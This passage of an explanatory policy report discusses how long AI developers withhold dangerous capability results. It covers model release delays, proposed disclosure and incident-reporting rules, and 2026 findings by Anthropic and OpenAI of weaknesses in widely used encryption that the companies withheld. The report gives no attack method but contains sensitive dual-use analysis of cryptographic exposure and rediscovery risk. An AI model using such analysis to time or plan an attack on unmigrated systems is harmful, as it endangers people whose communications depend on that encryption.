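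They also disagree about conditions. Amodei prefers to block training or deployment of models above certain capability levels until safety and security have improved, because this gives developers a reason to build better safeguards. The AI Futures Project would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research. Lifland argues that because the science of risk assessment is immature, regulators would have to make contested judgements about whether a model is safe enough. A limit on computing power is easier to state as a number, although somebody still has to choose it. Any publication delay that ends when a result is "safe" would require similarly contested judgements. The difficulty is smaller when the delay ends with a specific event, such as the release of a patch.

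### Proposed rules for publication and reporting

In a survey taken while OpenAI was withholding GPT-2, 59% of 524 AI researchers agreed that institutions should review machine-learning research for potential harms before publication. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues ran the survey in September and October 2019 among people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Only about 17% of those invited took part, and researchers interested in ethics may have been more likely to reply. The question was also about review, which has no set length and need not delay publication. The survey is now seven years old and dates from a time when the worst thing a language model was likely to produce was fake news.

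The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, issued six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), none of which sets the length of a delay. It asked researchers to describe the possible consequences of their work, and research leaders to review those consequences early and commend people who identify them. It asked conferences and journals to consider the consequences in peer review and to set up a separate process for the riskiest papers. Biologists had found that too many people know a result by the time an editor sees it, and early review would help with that problem.

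In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien, Ee and colleagues proposed a reporting system adapted from software security. A developer or outside tester who found a dangerous capability would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would assess the report and pass it to the agencies and companies able to prepare a defence. If the bicycle-lock trick worked on a dozen chatbots, the team could make one report instead of twelve.

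Such a coordinator could also keep industry-wide records, like those software security teams keep, and publish how long defences against each kind of danger usually take. But every report would add to a central store of dangerous findings, and a leak from that store could do more harm than a leak from any one company.

More recent rules do set deadlines, but for reporting incidents to the authorities, not for publishing dangerous methods. A California law that took effect in January 2026, SB 53, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI allows between two and 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. Both require faster reports when the danger is more urgent, though the time limits are round numbers.

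Amodei's proposed legislation would require companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. The government could use a defined procedure to block a training run or release that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports these measures. They would give outsiders some power over delays that companies now begin and end on their own, but they concern models and incidents more than papers.

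### Measurements, conditions and round numbers

| Delay | What the developer withheld or postponed | Length | Basis for the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Trained model | 264 days, in stages | Roughly three-month steps; a measurement influenced the last |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Trained model | No end date | Condition: adequate safeguards |
| Flaws found by Mythos Preview | Technical details | Up to 135 days | Round numbers from software security |
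| US framework, June 2026 | General release | Up to 30 days | Round number |
| OpenAI's first pause | Training | Two weeks, longer for the largest runs | Round number, then a condition |
| OpenAI's second pause | Training | 11 days | Condition: additional safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Trained model | Release cancelled | Failed safety tests |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pre-training | At least six weeks | Round number, then a review |
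| Anthropic, November 2026 | General release of some models | No fixed length | Condition: better misuse classifiers |
| Anthropic's trial wait | Use of a new model in capabilities research | 14 days | Round number |

No developer in the table calculated the length of its delay from a measurement. Tests influenced the last stage of GPT-2's release and stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but they helped the developer decide whether to release a model, not how many days to wait. Several of the delays are multiples of a week or a month, which are convenient for planning but have no obvious connection with the speed of attackers or defenders.

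The conditions are better suited to withholding a dangerous finding because they at least refer to the work that the delay is meant to allow. However, OpenAI promised to resume training when it was "confident" and Anthropic when it was "satisfied", and only the companies can judge whether they are. A team withholding the bicycle-lock instructions could do better by naming a test in advance, such as the trick failing on 99 of 100 replacement locks, and having someone else run it.

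## The cryptographic weaknesses withheld in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and withheld the details. This is the most direct example of a publication delay on a capability result, because the companies are withholding the findings themselves, not a model. As of 7 December, nobody had announced a date or condition for publishing the details.

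### Public keys and their post-quantum replacements

Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate privately without first meeting to agree on a secret. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and a private key, which unlocks it. The keys are mathematically related, but working out the private key from the public one should take more computing than anyone has. One such system, RSA, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and needs much shorter keys. Computers use these systems for key establishment, which means agreeing on a secret for encrypting a conversation, and for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or made a program.

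A large enough quantum computer could break both systems. Nobody has built one yet, but governments and companies are already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer. NIST, the US standards agency, has published standards for two main replacements, ML-KEM for key establishment and ML-DSA for signatures. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

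### The lattice papers that Anthropic published

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic gave several outside cryptographers results about lattices, which it published on 30 November. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the US government also saw the results before publication. The cryptographers belong to the newly formed Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which released its own assessment on the day of publication.

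The main result is a quantum attack on structured lattices, the kind that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), enlarging each component of such a lattice adds much less security than cryptographers had believed. But the two standards keep their components at a fixed size and gain strength by adding more of them, so the attack has little practical effect on them. CIRG estimated that even against their smallest versions, it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks that are already impractical.

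In the bicycle-lock model, this puts the harm from publication (*h*) close to zero, so Anthropic had no reason to wait beyond the two weeks reviewers took to check the work. CIRG expects other researchers to improve the attack soon, which could raise *h* later. That is also a reason to publish early, so that cryptographers can test how far the attack goes before the whole world depends on these standards. CIRG recommended that NIST standardise more systems with different mathematical foundations, which will take time.

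### The weaknesses that remain private

The other findings are weaknesses in the mathematics underlying encryption in use today. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not immediately threaten the public. They said they had promptly told the US government but would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

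Private talks had begun in the summer. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for Axios that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had warned the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government then asked them to pause the work.

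VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies agreed. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, two unnamed sources said that they had. One said that Anthropic paused in October, and both said that Google had practically stopped in November.

On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but it did not name the companies or the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The NSA and two other agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". That night eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged organisations to adopt the new post-quantum standards as soon as possible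 (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

The warning came two days after the lattice papers, and the two were easy to confuse. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the warning as a response to the papers. Bitcoin, which depends on public-key signatures, fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the joint statement of 5 December as part of a coordinated attempt by the companies and the government to calm people.

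The government may soon control more than this one delay. Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering requiring AI companies to use staff with security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work and to show the agency any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal rules.

### How long defenders need

In the bicycle-lock model, a delay ends when defenders are ready or at the rediscovery limit, whichever comes first. Migration plans give some idea of the time defenders need (*D*).

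| Systems | Target for migration | Months from 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own | First half of 2027 | Up to 7 |
| Google's, as planned before the warning | 2029 | Up to 37 |
| Most important federal systems, key establishment | 31 December 2030 | 49 |
| Most important federal systems, signatures | 31 December 2031 | 61 |
| Other federal systems | 2035 | Up to 109 |

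An executive order of 22 June set the deadlines for 2030 and 2031. *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that they cover high-value assets and systems whose failure could have severe or catastrophic effects. Separate rules require new purchases for national security systems to resist quantum attacks from 1 January 2027. The Hacker News (2026) describes 2035 as the government's previous target, set in 2022, but Matishak and Martin write that the June order gives agencies until 2035 to finish.

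None of these dates measures *D*. Officials set the federal deadlines before the warning, with quantum computers in mind. Anthropic and OpenAI had also planned to take several years but now aim to finish within seven months, so plans made without urgency can greatly overstate the time needed. But the two companies have skilled staff and know exactly what the danger is. A power company may own equipment whose cryptography is fixed for its working life. For equipment that owners cannot yet upgrade, the NSA suggests larger versions of existing systems, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap.

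An ordinary 90-day deadline for disclosing software flaws, counted from the NSA's warning, would expire on 2 March 2027, perhaps before even Anthropic and OpenAI have finished migrating. Waiting for the last federal agency to migrate could take nine years. The holders therefore have to decide which organizations to wait for.

The holders could set the delay by a rule, publishing once the remaining monthly harm from publication (*h*) drops below the monthly loss from delay (*c*). Suppose *h* falls in proportion to the share of systems still exposed, and nobody else finds the method. If *h* starts at ten times *c*, they should publish once 90% of the exposure has gone, and if it starts at a hundred times *c*, once 99% has gone. If half of the remaining exposure disappears every year, the delay lasts 3.3 years in the first case and 6.6 in the second. If half disappears every six months, the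 delay is half as long. A tenfold error in *h* therefore matters about as much here as a twofold error in the speed of migration, and the speed is far easier to measure.

### What two discoveries reveal about rediscovery

Two companies found weaknesses within a few months of each other, so others could too. But the companies did not say whether they had found the same weakness. If they found different ones, neither has rediscovered the other's result, though there may be more weaknesses for attackers to find.

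Even if both companies found the same weakness, a single coincidence gives very little information about the rate of rediscovery (*r*). Suppose one company made the discovery a month after the other. If rediscoveries occur at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the average wait runs from eight days to more than three years. With *h* at three times *c*, the rediscovery limit could be anywhere from nine days to 3.6 years. Both companies also had unreleased models that few attackers could match, so the rate for attackers is probably lower.

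It may rise when those models, or others like them, become widely available. Open-weight models in 2026 trailed the leading released models by roughly three to eight months. If, in January 2027, the companies released the models that found the weaknesses, open-weight models of similar general ability might appear between April and September. Someone would still have to point one at the right problem and pay for the computing. But this could happen years before the federal deadlines, and the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI are adding to their products would not stop it.

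Theft is another route, and VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. Like any leak, theft adds to *r*, and giving fewer people access reduces the risk. Faisal (2026) reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the NSA asked the companies to confine further research to a small team working closely with the agency.

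### Messages that somebody has already recorded

The NSA says that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later. Once they have a practical method, they can read that data, even if the sender switched to new encryption years earlier. Bicycle locks don't have this problem, because replacing a weak lock protects the bicycle from then on.

The simple model assumes that publication does no harm after *D*. Here some harm remains even after the migration is complete, and it shrinks only as old secrets lose their value. Suppose an eavesdropper recorded a message in 2026 that needs to stay private until 2036. Publishing a practical method in 2027 would expose it nine years too early. Waiting until 2031 would reduce that to five years, provided the eavesdropper does not find the method independently. Some medical records stay sensitive for a lifetime, so anyone withholding the method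 until no recorded message mattered could wait for decades.

Signatures are easier to protect than key establishment, because an attacker who learns to forge the old kind can do little once computers stop accepting it. Completed migration is therefore a better condition for publishing an attack on signatures than for publishing one on key establishment.

Recording also makes it harmful to delay the warning, because eavesdroppers could record more encrypted data each month that people kept using the weak encryption. If Anthropic paused its work in October at the NSA's request, the agency knew enough to worry at least a month before it warned the public. It could have told people then to migrate, without revealing a method.

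### The case for withholding the methods

A method for attacking a widely used cryptographic system may work on thousands of products, so the potential harm is large. If the attack requires enormous computing power, publishing it would mainly help hostile states, but further research could reduce the computing power needed.

Defenders can also act without knowing the method. A software vendor usually needs the details of a flaw to write a patch, and the scientists who tested antitoxins against botulinum type H needed a sample of the bacterium. But here a replacement already exists, so a bank can install ML-KEM without knowing what is wrong with its old system. Secrecy therefore hinders defenders less, which is probably the best reason for withholding the methods while migration is under way.

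Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepts that the government should decide "who sees what when", because it has an unusually strong interest in encryption. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports part of this case. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls responsible disclosure essential when people need time to assess a threat and prepare for it.

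### The case for openness

Goldwasser objects to slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed. She also argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar ones. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that.

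Anthropic and OpenAI cited this argument in their joint statement, although both had reportedly paused such research. Geo News quotes one source saying that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," and expects foreign companies to continue the work.

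The argument is stronger against a pause in research than against a publication delay. A pause denies defenders early warning of the next weakness, and the only results it keeps from foreign attackers are ones they could have stolen. A publication delay withholds a method that already exists, which can be worthwhile even if adversaries will eventually find it themselves. If they would need five years and most systems can migrate in two, the delay protects people until most systems have migrated, but it achieves much less if adversaries would need only three months. Goldwasser is probably right that secrecy cannot last, but the length of a delay depends on how soon secrecy will fail.

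Defenders may also need more information than they have received. An organisation that cannot replace everything at once needs to know which systems are weakest. The NSA did not say, so outsiders guessed. On the day the agency's new advice appeared, the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) compared it with the older lists in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*. He concluded that elliptic-curve systems with 256-bit keys were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, while RSA might serve for a while. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said he had been briefed, and he told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Matishak and Martin point out that the guidance tells operators to remove certain algorithms but does not describe them as broken or weakened, and that none of them is currently approved for national security systems anyway.

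If Valsorda is right, attackers can read the same clues, so withholding the algorithm's name protects little and confuses less expert defenders. If he is wrong, many organisations may replace the wrong systems first. The government could name the affected algorithms and say roughly how practical the attack is without publishing the method. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) wants officials to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and wants NIST rather than the NSA to speak publicly for the government.

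### Evidence for a date or a condition

Migration is the easiest to measure. Companies that carry a large share of internet traffic could count how many connections still use the affected systems, and regulators could ask banks, hospitals and power companies about equipment that has not been migrated. With those counts, the holders could announce that they will publish when exposure falls below a stated level, and set a backstop date based on how fast exposure has been falling.

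They also need an estimate of how much computation an attack takes. CIRG supplied one for the lattice papers, and a cleared panel could do the same for the withheld methods. Breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key normally takes about 2^128 operations. If a new method reduced that to 2^110, attackers still could not carry it out, and publication would mainly help researchers. If it reduced that to 2^70, a state could probably read selected messages already. The panel would have to repeat the estimate as the method improved.

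To learn whether others could rediscover the weaknesses, the panel could test each new open-weight model on the same mathematical problem, using isolated computers. If models repeatedly solved it, that would be a reason to publish sooner, or at least to tell defenders much more. A similar paper from researchers elsewhere would also be a reason, since little would then remain secret.

Outsiders cannot check which algorithms the weaknesses affect, what an attack would cost, whether the two companies found the same thing, or how many people know about it. They have to take the companies' word that the post-quantum standards are safe from these particular methods. They also cannot calculate how long the delay has already lasted, because the companies have withheld the dates of discovery. The joint statement does not include digital fingerprints like those Anthropic published for the flaws Mythos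 Preview found, so outsiders cannot later use it to confirm when the companies wrote down their methods.

The NSA's interest is also hard to judge. It protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it could use a withheld method during the delay. Soghoian argues that the government's procedure for weighing secrecy against public safety is biased towards secrecy. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, Wang (2026) speculates that the agency knew of the elliptic-curve weakness for at least eleven years and spoke up only when AI models could find it. Wang infers this mainly from the agency's old recommendations, which is weak evidence. The NSA's public warning makes any such method less useful for spying, because it encourages people to abandon the weak systems. An inspector with access to the agency's files and the companies' reports could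 settle the question by comparing their dates.
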